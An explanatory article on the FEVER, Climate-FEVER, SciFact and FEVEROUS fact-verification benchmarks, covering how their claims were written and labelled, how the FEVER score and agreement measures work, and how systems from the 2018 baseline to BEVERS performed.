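# FEVER, Climate-FEVER and SciFact: benchmarks for machine fact verification and how they differ

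## What does a fact-verification benchmark ask a system to do?

In language technology research, fact verification is the task of deciding whether a body of text supports or contradicts a claim. A benchmark for the task consists of a set of claims, a fixed collection of documents (the corpus), human annotators' answers, and a rule for scoring a system's answers against theirs. The most widely studied is FEVER (Fact Extraction and VERification), which Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues released in 2018. It contains 185,445 short claims to be checked against the introductory sections of Wikipedia pages.

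Two later benchmarks adapt FEVER's design to other subjects. *CLIMATE-FEVER* (Diggelmann, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2021) collects 1,535 claims about climate change from the internet and pairs each with five sentences from Wikipedia. SciFact, introduced in *Fact or Fiction* (Wadden, Lin and colleagues, 2020), has 1,409 biomedical claims to check against a corpus of 5,183 research paper abstracts. Separate teams made the two benchmarks, the first at ETH Zurich, two other universities and Google, and the second at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI. Despite Climate-FEVER's name, neither is an official round of the FEVER shared task, the competition that FEVER's makers opened in 2018.

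### One claim, three steps

One claim in FEVER is "The Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the USA." A system receives only this sentence, with no speaker, date or surrounding article. To check it, the system needs one sentence from each of two Wikipedia pages. The page on the 1992 Los Angeles riots gives "the Rodney King riots" as another name for them and places them in Los Angeles County, California. The page on the county describes it as the most populous in the country. The name that links the two sentences, Los Angeles, does not appear in the claim.

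Most systems divide the work into three subtasks, described in *A Review on Fact Extraction and Verification* (Bekoulis, Papagiannopoulou and Deligiannis, 2021). Document retrieval searches the corpus and keeps the most relevant pages. Sentence retrieval picks out the sentences on those pages that bear on the claim. Claim verification compares the claim with those sentences and assigns a label. The first system that Thorne and colleagues built for FEVER kept the five pages whose wording was closest to the claim, selected five sentences from them, and passed those sentences to a model trained to judge whether one text follows from another.

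*The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) reports that most of the 23 teams in the first competition kept this order. Some merged the last two steps, and others added a step to discard inconsistent evidence. In the three-step version, later steps cannot correct an early miss. If the page on Los Angeles County is not among the five pages the search returns, the verdict step has no information about population.

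The verdict step alone is natural language inference, also called textual entailment, an older task in which the system receives both the statement and the passage to judge it against. In fact verification, the system must also search for the evidence. This can be harder than searching for the answer to a question, because a question usually contains words that lead to its answer, while the evidence against a false claim may have little in common with the claim. Thorne and colleagues give the example "Fiji's largest island is Kauai." A sentence calling Kauai the oldest Hawaiian island refutes this, though the claim doesn't mention Hawaii.

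The Rodney King claim is harder than most. In FEVER, 16.82% of claims need a combination of sentences as evidence, and 12.15% need sentences from more than one page. The rest can each be checked against a single sentence.

### The three labels

FEVER has three labels, and the other two benchmarks keep them with small changes. SUPPORTED means that the evidence gives good reason to believe the claim, and REFUTED means that it gives good reason to disbelieve it. NEI, "not enough information" (NOINFO in SciFact), covers claims that the corpus cannot settle. FEVER's annotators had to judge each claim only from the selected sentences, without using their own knowledge of the world.

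That rule produces some verdicts that look odd at first. Thorne and colleagues advised annotators to label the claim "Shakira is Canadian" NEI rather than REFUTED when the evidence is a sentence describing her as a Colombian singer, because a person can hold two citizenships and the sentence does not exclude that. The rule is hard to apply consistently across 185,445 claims. Bekoulis and colleagues reproduce a REFUTED example in which the claim is "Rogue appears in Canadian comic books" and the evidence is a sentence about a superhero who appears in American comic books. That label is lenient by the standard applied to Shakira, since a character can appear in the comics of two countries.

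NEI is the least stable of the three labels. It is meant for FEVER claims that no amount of information in Wikipedia would settle, but in practice annotators used it when they found nothing, having been advised to spend no more than two or three minutes on a claim. After the 2018 competition, volunteers and organisers examined evidence that the competing systems had found for 618 claims. Thorne and colleagues report that 87 claims labelled NEI should have been labelled SUPPORTED (44) or REFUTED (43). The volunteers chose claims that many systems had got wrong, so the rate is a poor guide to FEVER as a whole, but the corrections show that some claims were labelled NEI because annotators missed evidence that was in Wikipedia.

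The "not enough information" label also means different things in different datasets. Vladika and Matthes (2023) point out in *Scientific Fact-Checking* that in SciFact it means none of the candidate abstracts contains suitable evidence, while in other scientific datasets it can mean that relevant evidence exists but is inconclusive. A system trained on data that uses one meaning will make mistakes on data that uses the other, even if it interprets every sentence correctly.

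### Supported is not the same as true

Thorne and colleagues deliberately avoided the labels TRUE and FALSE because, they wrote, Wikipedia was their source but not the only one worth considering in verification. A FEVER label therefore records how a claim compares with the June 2017 copy of Wikipedia they used. The Rodney King claim would keep its label even if another county overtook Los Angeles in population.

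Errors in the corpus pass into the labels in the same way. FEVER's claim writers were told that some of the Wikipedia text might be inaccurate and that checking it was not their job. Wikipedia can also contradict itself. While reviewing their system's mistakes, Thorne and colleagues found Pakistan's economy ranked 41st in the world on one page and 42nd on another, so a claim giving either rank has evidence for and against it.

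The distinction is easy to miss, partly because the literature blurs it. The report on the 2018 competition describes the task as predicting the "veracity" of claims. Earlier work did mean truth. *Fact Checking* (Vlachos and Riedel, 2014) defined fact-checking as assigning a truth value to a claim made in a particular context, and counted the speaker, the date and the weighing of several sources as part of the task. FEVER drops nearly all of that, leaving a narrower question, but one that annotators can agree on and a program can score.

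Both of the later teams also narrowed their aims. Wadden and colleagues attach each SciFact label to a pair of one claim and one abstract, because they say a general verdict on a scientific claim would require a systematic review by a team of experts. Diggelmann and colleagues go further, arguing that a final verdict is impossible in principle because evidence can at best refute a hypothesis. This argument is reasonable for a broad causal claim about the climate, but much less persuasive for a claim about where a riot took place. The Climate-FEVER team still assigned an overall label to each claim, with the stated aim of measuring how a FEVER-trained system performs.

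### What came before FEVER

Vlachos and Riedel built an early dataset from the work of journalists. They examined 221 statements that Channel 4's fact-checking blog and the American site PolitiFact had judged, and kept 106. They left out predictions, claims about causes, statements that did not concern facts, and those whose verdicts relied on sources not available online. Each remaining statement had a verdict on a five-point scale from TRUE to FALSE. They also left out the journalists' written analyses, because a system could have learned to predict the verdict from cues such as a sceptical tone, without checking the statement.

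A collection of 106 claims is too small to train a system on. William Yang Wang's 2017 dataset raised the number to 12,800 by including all the claims available from PolitiFact, but Thorne and colleagues note that the evidence was still in a form only people could use. Systems had to judge each claim from its wording and from facts about the speaker.

In the Fake News Challenge, also from 2017, systems received a headline and a news article and had to decide whether the article agreed with the headline, disagreed with it, discussed it without taking a position, or was unrelated to it. Fifty teams took part. But the material came from only 300 claims and about 2,600 articles, and the organisers supplied the article each time, so systems did not have to search for evidence. FEVER's contribution was to combine more than 100,000 claims with a large corpus to search and gold evidence that a scoring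 program could check. The gold evidence consists of the sentences that annotators marked as settling each claim.

### The measures

Accuracy is the share of claims a system labels correctly. Whether an accuracy is good depends on the mix of labels in the test set. FEVER's test set has equal numbers of all three labels, so a system that answers NEI every time scores 33.3%.

Precision and recall suit the search for evidence. Precision is the share of the returned sentences that are correct; recall is the share of the correct sentences that the system returned. Suppose a system returns five sentences for the Rodney King claim and both of the needed ones are among them. Its precision is 2/5, or 40%, and its recall 2/2, or 100%. F1 combines the two figures in a way that punishes a low value of either:

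F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Here the F1 is 0.57. A second system that returns only the sentence about the riots has a precision of 100%, a recall of 50% and an F1 of 0.67. It scores higher although its evidence does not prove the claim. FEVER therefore credits recall only when a system returns a complete set of evidence, which would give the second system a recall of zero. In the 2018 results that Thorne and colleagues published, a team called Papelo had a precision of 92.18%, a recall of 50.02% and an F1 of 64.85%, while the team from University College London had 22.16%, 82.84% and 34.97%. University College London still finished second and Papelo fourth, because the official ranking depended on correct labels with complete evidence and did not directly penalize extra sentences.

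Macro-F1 applies the same formula to labels. It computes an F1 for each label and takes the plain average, so rare labels count as much as common ones. If 80 of 100 claims are SUPPORTED, 10 are REFUTED and 10 are NEI, a system that always answers SUPPORTED has an accuracy of 80%. Its F1 is 0.89 on SUPPORTED and zero on the other two labels, which gives a macro-F1 of 0.30. Common labels dominate micro-F1, which pools all the individual decisions before computing a single F1, and weighted F1, which averages the per-label scores in proportion to label frequency.

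The Fake News Challenge had this weakness. Its official score gave a quarter of the credit for telling related articles from unrelated ones and the rest for identifying the right position. Hanselowski, PVS and colleagues (2018), in *A Retrospective Analysis of the Fake News Challenge Stance Detection Task*, calculated that a system that separated out the unrelated articles perfectly and labelled all the others "discuss" would score 0.833, above the winner's 0.820. But its macro-F1 would be 0.444, below the winner's 0.582.

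Even macro-F1 scores are comparable across papers only if the papers use the same formula. Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, found two formulas in use under that name. The first averages the labels' F1 scores, and *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) gives it as the common definition. The second averages precision and recall across labels, then computes one F1 from those averages. The two can differ by as much as 0.5 on the same predictions.

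The last group of measures concerns the annotators. If two people label the same claims and often disagree, the answers that systems have to match are themselves doubtful. The raw rate of agreement is misleading, because people who label at random also agree some of the time. With 95% of items in one category, two annotators who guessed in those proportions would agree on 90.5% of them. Chance-corrected measures therefore ask how much of the agreement beyond chance the annotators achieved:

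agreement = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

A result of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The measures differ in how they estimate chance agreement. In an example from Artstein and Poesio's *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, two annotators sort 100 items into two categories and agree on 70. One puts 30 items in the first category and the other puts 40 there. Cohen's kappa uses each annotator's own category proportions, so expected agreement is 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.54 and kappa is (0.70 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54), or 0.348. Fleiss' kappa, which can handle more than two annotators, pools their proportions. Despite its name, it extends the older Scott's pi, not Cohen's kappa. Krippendorff's alpha also pools the proportions, but it corrects for small samples and can treat some disagreements as worse than others.

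| Measure | Basis for expected agreement | Result in the example | Reported for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | Each annotator's own label frequencies | 0.348 | SciFact: 0.75 |
| Fleiss' kappa | Label frequencies of all annotators together | 0.341 | FEVER: 0.68 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | As Fleiss' kappa, with a small-sample correction | 0.344 | Climate-FEVER: 0.334 |

The agreement formulas give almost the same result on the same data, but the three benchmarks' figures come from different data, so they are not directly comparable. SciFact's annotators each judged one claim against one abstract they were given, while FEVER's also had to find the evidence, although Wadden and colleagues call SciFact's 0.75 comparable with FEVER's 0.68. The mix of labels also affects agreement. When Hanselowski and colleagues had five people label 200 pairs from the Fake News Challenge, Fleiss' kappa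 was 0.686 overall but 0.218 for the same people once the easy "unrelated" pairs were set aside. The choice of formula cannot explain why Climate-FEVER's 0.334 is so far below the other two figures. Its annotators judged single sentences against long, many-sided claims, so the figure reflects the difficulty of the material at least as much as the annotators' care.

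## How were FEVER's claims written and labelled?

Annotators wrote all of FEVER's claims, starting from sentences in Wikipedia. Annotators then labelled each claim and recorded the evidence, without knowing which sentence the claim came from. Thorne and colleagues used 50 annotators, all native speakers of US English, 25 of whom only wrote claims.

### From a sentence to a claim

The team took a June 2017 copy of Wikipedia and sampled sentences from the introductions of about 50,000 popular pages. These were 5,000 pages from a list of the most visited, plus the pages they linked to.

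A writer received one of these sentences at random and wrote several claims from it. Each claim had to state a single fact about the subject of the page, name that subject directly, and avoid vague wording such as "might be". One source sentence, from the page on India, lists the country's neighbours by compass direction. Claims written from it include "India borders 6 countries", which requires counting the neighbours, and "The Republic of India is situated between Pakistan and Burma", which requires some knowledge of geography.

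Writers given only the source sentence would have produced mostly paraphrases, which a system could verify by matching words. But letting them use their own knowledge freely would have led to many claims that nobody could check in Wikipedia. As a compromise, the team also gave them a "dictionary" containing the first sentence of each page linked from the source sentence. The entry for China described it as the most populous country in the world, so a third claim about India describes one of its land borders as being "with the world's most populous country". To verify that claim, a system needs information about China, which the claim does not name.

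### Six mutations

Writers then altered their claims in up to six ways, which the team called mutations. The guidelines illustrate them with the claim "Barack Obama toured the UK."

| Mutation | Example | If the original is true, the new claim is |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrase | President Obama visited some places in the United Kingdom. | true |
| Negate | Obama has never been to the UK before. | false |
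| Substitute something similar | Barack Obama visited France. | true or false |
| Substitute something dissimilar | Barack Obama attended the White House Correspondents' Dinner. | true or false |
| Make more specific | Barack Obama made a state visit to London. | true or false |
| Make more general | Barack Obama visited a country in the EU. | true |

Annotators labelled a mutated claim, such as "Barack Obama visited France", only in the second stage, based on what they found in Wikipedia, so the type of mutation did not determine the label. Writers could use their own knowledge and make up misinformation for the mutations, but not for the original claims. They spent up to about a minute on each mutation.

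Writers had the most trouble with negation. In trials, most struggled to do more than add "not" to the original claim, so the team gave them extra examples and changed the interface to highlight any mutation containing "not". These changes only partly helped, and many finished claims still contain clues to their label in their wording.

The claims are short, with a mean of 9.4 tokens (words and punctuation marks), and some contain very little information. Annotators in the second stage flagged 6.63% of claims as too vague or ambiguous, such as "Sons of Anarchy premiered", and the team excluded these. Similar claims remained in the dataset. *Fool Me Twice* (2021), which presents a game for writing harder claims, lists "The Shining was directed" under SUPPORTED, "Lisa Kudrow was in a car" under NEI and "Toy Story is incapable of being a film" under REFUTED. It attributes such claims to the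 lack of a clear definition of a good FEVER claim.

People seem unlikely to spread the claim about *Toy Story* as a rumour. Thorne and Vlachos, two of FEVER's makers, raised the same concern about realism in *Evidence-based Factual Error Correction* (2021), when they released the unaltered facts behind some 65,000 of the claims for training systems that correct errors. They cautioned that a system that learns to undo annotators' mutations may not have been trained on the range of errors that real documents contain.

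### Finding the evidence

An annotator in the second stage saw the claim, the introduction of the page it came from, and the introductions of the pages linked there. They could add any other Wikipedia page by pasting in its address.

About one claim in six can be supported or refuted only by combining sentences. For example, refuting "Colin Firth is a Gemini" takes one sentence from the actor's page, which gives his birthday as 10 September, and one from a second page, which gives the dates of Gemini as 21 May to 21 June. More often, a claim has alternative pieces of evidence. Annotators marked more than one sentence as suitable for 31.75% of claims, and where each is enough by itself, a system has to return only one.

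Annotators knew which Wikipedia page a claim came from, which gave them an advantage over the systems. Someone who knows that "David Beckham was with United" comes from the footballer's page will read "United" as Manchester United, even though Wikipedia covers many other Uniteds, including an airline. The dataset records the original page, but Thorne and colleagues argue that systems should use it only in training and development.

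### The rule of caution

The NEI label for "Shakira is Canadian" came from a general instruction to err on the side of caution. To refute that claim, an annotator would need a statement as explicit as "She was denied Canadian citizenship."

As they worked, the annotators added rules that extended this reasoning. A list of someone's jobs may be incomplete, so an article that introduces a person as an actor cannot refute the claim that they were a lawyer. To refute a claim that someone appeared in a film, an annotator needed evidence that the person was born after the film came out or made their acting debut years later. Where only one answer is possible, as with a place of birth, evidence of a different answer is enough to refute the claim.

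The guidelines do not apply the rule consistently. Their first worked example marks "Water occurs artificially" as REFUTED by a sentence stating that water "also occurs in nature", although water can do both, just as a person can have two nationalities. Annotators who learned from that example had good reason to be unsure about the Shakira claim.

Three years later, some of the same researchers dropped the rule in *FEVEROUS* (Aly, Guo and colleagues, 2021), which extended FEVER's design to tables as well as text. They called an NEI verdict on the Shakira claim "rather forced and unnatural". Annotators instead labelled a claim REFUTED if they answered yes to the question "Would you consider yourself misled by the claim given the evidence you found?" Aly and colleagues concede that this makes labels depend more on what an annotator expects a Wikipedia page to mention. Agreement between annotators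 was about the same as in FEVER (a kappa of 0.65 against 0.68), though FEVEROUS claims are more than twice as long and harder to check.

The same claim with the same evidence is therefore labelled NEI in one dataset and REFUTED in the other. The boundary between the two labels is partly a convention, which a system can learn only from examples.

### NEI claims have no evidence

Annotators who chose NEI did not record any sentences, which is reasonable because no sentence settles such a claim. But the verdict step learns from claims paired with evidence and a label, so anyone who trains a system on FEVER has to supply evidence for the 24.5% of training claims labelled NEI.

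Permission to use outside knowledge in mutations is probably not the main source of NEI claims. *CFEVER* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2024) repeated the FEVER procedure with the Chinese Wikipedia and told writers not to use outside knowledge at all, yet 24.2% of its training set is NEI.

Thorne and colleagues tried two ways to supply the missing evidence for NEI claims. They paired each claim with either a random sentence from anywhere in Wikipedia or a sentence from the page that a search ranked closest to the claim. When they gave their best verdict model the gold evidence for the other two labels, it reached 88.00% accuracy after training with random sentences and 80.82% after training with sentences from the closest page. In the complete system, which had to find its own evidence, training with sentences from the closest page worked better. That version got 32.57% of development claims right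 with correct evidence, compared with 23.53% for the version trained with random sentences.

A random sentence is easy to recognise as irrelevant because it is on a different topic from the claim. A real search returns sentences on the right topic, many of which neither support nor refute the claim. The training data for the model trained with random sentences had no such examples labelled NotEnoughInfo, and the model tended to classify them as supporting or refuting the claim.

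Qiu, Han and Huang (2026), in *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, produced a more extreme version of the failure. They trained simple word-weighting models on a subset of FEVER in which every NEI claim came with a fixed marker for "no evidence". The models' F1 on NEI was 1.000 when the test claims had the same marker, but 0.000 when the marker was replaced with sentences that shared many words with the claims but did not settle whether they were true.

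The FEVER test was a small side experiment, but Qiu and colleagues saw the same collapse in stronger language models on SciFact. After training with the marker, a model recognised none of 54 NEI cases that people had confirmed as related but insufficient. Training on a mixture of five kinds of NEI evidence raised the share recognised to 91.5%. Two systems "trained on FEVER" may therefore have learned different things about NEI, because FEVER leaves its users to choose the evidence for NEI claims. FEVEROUS filled this gap by requiring annotators to record the most relevant sentences for those claims too.

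### Size and splits

The 185,445 claims fall into four sets. Thorne and colleagues put all claims written from the same Wikipedia page into the same set.

| Set in the dataset paper | SUPPORTED | REFUTED | NEI | Total | Use in the 2018 shared task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 80,035 | 29,775 | 35,639 | 145,449 | Training |
| Development | 3,333 | 3,333 | 3,333 | 9,999 | Development |
| Test | 3,333 | 3,333 | 3,333 | 9,999 | Development |
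| Reserved | 6,666 | 6,666 | 6,666 | 19,998 | Test |

The last column explains why the shared task's development set has 19,998 claims, twice as many as the dataset paper's. The shared task keeps the same training set and uses the reserved portion as its test set. That leaves 185,445 − 145,449 − 19,998 = 19,998 claims, which are the dataset paper's development and test sets combined. A result on "the FEVER test set" can therefore refer to the dataset paper's 9,999 claims, whose labels the organisers have since published, or to the shared task's 19,998, whose labels they kept hidden for the competition.

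In the training set, 55% of claims are SUPPORTED and only 20% are REFUTED. This is partly because Wikipedia supports the claims that writers took directly from it, as well as rephrased and more general versions of those claims. For the other sets, the team randomly discarded claims with the more common labels until all three labels were equally frequent. A system that learns label frequencies from the training set will therefore choose SUPPORTED too often in the test.

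### How accurate are the labels?

FEVER's kappa of 0.68 is based on 7,506 claims, about 4% of the total, each labelled by five annotators. Lin and colleagues report a higher figure, 0.7934, for the Chinese version. But when they reviewed 700 of their claims, they judged the label and evidence correct in 84.4% of cases, compared with 91.2% in a similar review of 227 claims by FEVER's makers. The reviewers may have differed in strictness, but annotators can also agree on wrong answers.

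Roughly 20 of the 227 claims in FEVER's review failed, but only 4 of them had the wrong label. Most of the others had the right label but insufficient evidence. The 4 wrong labels are 1.8% of the sample, which is compatible with a true rate between about 0.5% and 4.5%. Insufficient evidence is an easy mistake to make, and FEVER's guidelines contain an example. They present one sentence as fully supporting the claim that George Washington was a soldier "born in 1732", but the sentence as printed gives no date of birth.

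Missing evidence is much more common than wrong labels. For 1% of the claims, expert annotators with no time limit searched all of Wikipedia for every sentence that could serve as evidence. Measured against the experts' selections, the ordinary annotators had a precision of 95.42% and a recall of 72.36%, meaning that nearly all the evidence they selected was good but they missed more than a quarter of what the experts found.

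Much of the unrecorded evidence was redundant. For "Akshay Kumar is an actor", an expert added 34 sentences, most of them entries from a list of his films. The guidelines also instructed annotators to add only the first of several equally relevant supplementary sentences. Still, a system gets no credit for returning an unrecorded sentence. Thorne and colleagues examined 961 of their first system's wrong answers and found that in 21.85% of them it had retrieved valid evidence that the annotators had not recorded.

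Overlooked evidence can make an NEI label wrong but does not change a SUPPORTED or REFUTED label. In the check of 618 claims after the 2018 competition, Thorne and colleagues report 87 mistaken NEI labels and only 3 errors in the other two labels. The volunteers also found 308 new sets of evidence for claims already labelled SUPPORTED or REFUTED, 280 of them single sentences.

The 87 mislabelled NEI claims are 14% of a sample drawn from the 18,846 test claims that at least one system got wrong, weighted towards those that many systems got wrong. Mislabelled claims are overrepresented in this sample, so 14% is not FEVER's error rate. If Wikipedia contains evidence for a claim labelled NEI, the better systems will find it, answer SUPPORTED or REFUTED, and be marked wrong. The sample does show that at least 87 of the 6,666 NEI labels in the test set, or 1.3%, were mistaken.

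### Later checks and a changing Wikipedia

*Evidence-Based Temporal Fact Verification* (2024) provides later, indirect evidence about the labels. It reports a check of 300 claims from T-FEVER, a collection of time-related claims derived from FEVER, in which 97% of the labels were correct. The errors were claims marked SUPPORTED or REFUTED that should have been NEI, the reverse of the pattern in 2018. One such claim was that the model Ashley Graham was on a magazine cover in 2018. It was labelled REFUTED because the evidence mentions her *Vogue* covers of 2017, but, as in the Shakira example, that evidence does not rule out the claim.

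*Mask-to-Correct+* (2026) gives two examples of what it considers annotation errors in data for training systems to correct claims. Annotators had accepted "A U.S. state is Phoenix, Arizona" as true, which is a clear error. The second example, "Exit the King is by a man", is unnaturally vague but not an error, since Eugène Ionesco wrote the play. Two examples are too few to show how common errors are.

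FEVER's labels refer to the 2017 copy of Wikipedia, so later changes matter only when a system uses a newer copy. For *KILT*, Petroni, Piktus and colleagues (2020) moved FEVER and ten other datasets to a single copy from August 2019. They looked for each piece of gold evidence in the new copy and dropped development and test items if the closest passage differed too much in wording. FEVER's development set had 13,332 SUPPORTED and REFUTED claims. The KILT version has 10,444, including some added from a later competition, so more than a fifth of the originals were lost after a little over two years of edits. Rewriting doesn't account for the whole loss, because the training set, which was not filtered in this way, also shrank by 4%. Editors can also rewrite a sentence without changing the fact in it, so the number of labels that changed must be smaller than the number of claims lost.

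In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) checked five question-answering datasets for outdated answers, using information they retrieved in July 2025. They looked only at questions whose answers can change over time, and found that 24% to 64% of the recorded answers were out of date, depending on the dataset. The figure was 37% for TriviaQA, which dates from 2017, as does FEVER's copy of Wikipedia. They did not test FEVER, and many of its claims, such as those about birthplaces and release dates, cannot go out of date.

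Some claims can become false over time. One example from Jiang and colleagues is a question about the world's most populous country, for which an older benchmark gives China and the correct answer is now India. The FEVER claim that India shares a land border with the world's most populous country was true in June 2017 but is now false. If a system checks it against today's Wikipedia and answers REFUTED, its answer will conflict with the 2017 evidence.

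## How is FEVER scored, and how well have systems done in its shared tasks?

The official measure on FEVER is the FEVER score. It is the share of claims for which a system chooses the right label and, unless the label is NEI, also returns at least one complete set of gold evidence. Each claim earns one point or none:

point = 1 if the label is right and (the label is NEI or the returned sentences include a complete gold set); otherwise 0

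FEVER score = total points / number of claims

The claim that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the USA has a gold evidence set of two sentences, one about the riots and one about Los Angeles County. Four possible answers would score as follows.

| Label given | Sentences returned | Evidence precision | Evidence recall | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUPPORTED | Both gold sentences | 100% | 100% | 1 |
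| SUPPORTED | Only the one about the riots | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| SUPPORTED | Both, plus three irrelevant ones | 40% | 100% | 1 |
| REFUTED | Both gold sentences | 100% | 100% | 0 |

A correct label with only half of the required evidence scores zero, but irrelevant sentences do not lower the score. Aly and colleagues, who kept this rule for FEVEROUS, explain that annotators are unlikely to have recorded all the valid evidence, so penalizing extra sentences would also penalize valid ones.

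Instead of penalizing extra sentences, the scoring program considers at most five per claim, as DeHaven and Scott (2023) note in *BEVERS*, which describes their own FEVER system. Without this cap, a system could return all of Wikipedia and never miss any evidence. The best policy under the cap is to return five sentences for every claim, even if it needs only one.

Because NEI answers are exempt from the evidence requirement, a system with a weak search can raise its score by answering NEI even when it assigns a higher probability to another label. Suppose a system gives a claim a 60% chance of being SUPPORTED and a 40% chance of being NEI, and its search finds complete evidence for half of the claims that need it. Answering SUPPORTED earns 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 points on average, while answering NEI earns 0.40.

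### The first baseline

Thorne and colleagues published their first system as a baseline for others to beat. It chose its five pages and five sentences with TF-IDF, a formula that gives a word more weight the more often it occurs in a text and the rarer it is in the collection. For the verdict, it used a decomposable attention model, a small neural network that matches each word of the claim with related words in the evidence, compares the matches and adds up the results. The team chose this model because it was then the best on a standard inference dataset among single models that had public code and needed no grammatical analysis.

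The model had to be trained on FEVER to label claims accurately. Given gold evidence, a version trained only on the standard inference dataset labelled 38.54% of development claims correctly, not far above the 33.3% expected from guessing. The versions trained on FEVER scored above 80%.

The full system lost much of that accuracy when searching for evidence. The five pages it retrieved contained complete evidence for 55.30% of the development claims that needed it, and the five sentences it selected from those pages did so for 44.22%. NEI claims make up a third of the set and need no evidence, so even a perfect verdict step could have scored at most 1/3 + 2/3 × 44.22%, or 62.81%.

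Fetching more pages would have raised the limit, since the 100 closest pages contained complete evidence for 86.59% of claims. But the verdict model performed poorly on long texts, and its label accuracy fell from 52.09% to 41.57% when Thorne and colleagues skipped sentence selection and gave it five whole pages.

On the dataset paper's test set, the system scored 31.87% with evidence required and 50.91% on labels alone. It therefore gave the right label without a complete gold evidence set for about 19 claims in every 100. Some of these labels were lucky guesses, and others rested on valid sentences that the annotators had not recorded. In the team's review of 961 failures, the search had found no correct evidence in 58.27% of cases, and the verdict step gave the wrong label despite suitable evidence in only 13.84%.

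### The 2018 contest

In the first shared task, each team could submit up to ten sets of answers between 24 and 27 July 2018. The baseline scored 27.45% on the contest's hidden test set.

Thorne and colleagues report that 19 of the 23 teams beat the baseline, but the baseline was weak. A program that answers NEI to every claim gets a FEVER score of 33.33%, which is higher than the baseline's score on either test set. Only 15 teams scored above 33.33%.

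One of those four teams had the best search in the contest, returning complete evidence for 86.07% of the claims that needed it, but its FEVER score was 28.67%. Its label accuracy was exactly 33.33%, and 86.07% of one third is 28.69%, close to its FEVER score, so the team probably gave every claim the same label, either SUPPORTED or REFUTED. The team didn't publish a description of its system with the results, and the cause may have been a simple error.

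The winner, with 64.21%, was UNC-NLP, a team from the University of North Carolina. Its system worked in three steps:

- To find pages, it matched keywords in the claim with page titles and ranked the results partly by how often people viewed each page.
- To choose sentences, it used a neural network that compared the claim with every sentence on those pages. The team trained it with gold evidence as positive examples and the other sentences as negative ones.
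- To reach a verdict, a second network read all the chosen sentences as one text. It also received the relevance scores from the sentence step, so it could give more weight to the most promising evidence.

Page titles are a good guide to finding the right page in FEVER because claim writers had to name the page's subject directly. Page views are also informative, since the writers worked from a sample of popular pages. Both would help less with a rumour about an obscure person.

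UNC-NLP had the lowest recall of the top three teams. It found complete evidence for 70.91% of the claims that needed it, compared with 82.84% for University College London in second place and 85.19% for a team from Darmstadt in third. But it labelled more claims correctly, with an accuracy of 68.21% against 67.62% and 65.46%. Its evidence also contained fewer irrelevant sentences, with a precision of 42.27% where the other two had less than 24%. Cleaner evidence may have made the verdict easier to predict, but the three teams also used different verdict models, so we can't tell from these results whether it did.

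Papelo had much higher precision, at 92.18%, but its low recall limited its possible score to 66.7%, compared with 88.6% for University College London. Papelo finished fourth with 57.36%, though its output might well have been more useful to a person who has to read the evidence.

Systems needed a good verdict step as well as a good search. The University of Arizona's evidence had exactly the same precision and recall as the baseline's, which suggests that the team reused the baseline's search. The team's verdict step relied on features such as the proportion of negated verbs, the presence of antonyms and the overlap in nouns. The system scored 19.00%, the lowest result in the contest.

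### FEVER scores after 2018

The organisers kept accepting entries on the hidden test set after the contest, so later systems can be compared directly with those from 2018. DeHaven and Scott list the main published results up to 2023.

Most of the early gains came from pretrained language models, which learn from large amounts of general text before researchers train them for a particular task. Soleimani, Monz and Worring used one called BERT to judge each sentence separately, then combined the verdicts with simple rules. KGAT linked the sentences in a network so the model could weigh them against each other. LisT5 used a much larger model, with 3 billion parameters, to process all the evidence at once. Stammbach's system processed whole pages when choosing sentences. ProoFVer generated a step-by-step logical proof for each verdict.

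| System | Year | Label accuracy | FEVER score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2018 | 48.84% | 27.45% |
| UNC-NLP | 2018 | 68.21% | 64.21% |
| Soleimani, Monz and Worring | 2020 | 71.86% | 69.66% |
| KGAT | 2020 | 74.07% | 70.38% |
| LisT5 | 2021 | 79.35% | 75.87% |
| Stammbach | 2021 | 79.20% | 76.80% |
| ProoFVer | 2022 | 79.47% | 76.82% |
| BEVERS | 2023 | 80.24% | 77.70% |

BEVERS contained few new ideas. DeHaven and Scott took the usual three steps and tested many combinations of settings for each. A version with a 300-million-parameter model scored 76.89%, slightly above every earlier published system, including those using models several times larger. Careful tuning might therefore have achieved some of the progress that earlier papers credited to new designs.

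BEVERS has a step for claims that need evidence from two pages. After an initial search, it follows the links in the retrieved sentences and considers the sentences on the linked pages. For the Rodney King claim, a link in the sentence about the riots could lead it to the page on Los Angeles County. To keep the new sentences from displacing good evidence, BEVERS multiplies each one's relevance score by the score of the sentence that led to it. This step raised recall on the development set from 92.03% to 94.41%.

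With recall that high, the evidence search accounts for few of the remaining errors. BEVERS mislabeled about 20% of test claims, and gave fewer than 3% the right label without complete evidence. The baseline gave 21% of the same claims the right label without complete evidence.

Combining sentences seems to matter less than FEVER's design suggests. A version of BEVERS that judged each sentence separately scored 76.09%, while a version that read all five sentences together scored 76.69%. The difference is small partly because only about one claim in six in the dataset needs more than one sentence.

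The score of 77.70% is the highest published result in this line of work, and Lin and colleagues still described BEVERS as the state of the art for complete FEVER systems in 2024. The public leaderboard gives no reliable figure for a newer record. In March 2026, CodaLab's *Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Challenge* (2018) listed a user called Dani above Mitchell DeHaven, with scores of 0.3965 and 0.4005. These are far too low to be the FEVER scores of leading systems and are closer to the evidence F1 of a system that always returns five sentences.

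### FEVEROUS adds tables

After an adversarial round, FEVER 2.0, the organisers based the 2021 shared task on FEVEROUS, a harder dataset of 87,026 claims. Evidence can come from almost any part of a Wikipedia article, including its tables, lists and information boxes. Aly and colleagues included tables because earlier large datasets had either ignored them or given the system the right table in advance.

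One claim names the screenwriter of the film *Red Sundown*, the author of the story it was based on, and three pen names the author used. To verify it, a system needs two cells from the film's information box and a sentence from the author's page. About 28% of the evidence sets combine text and tables in this way.

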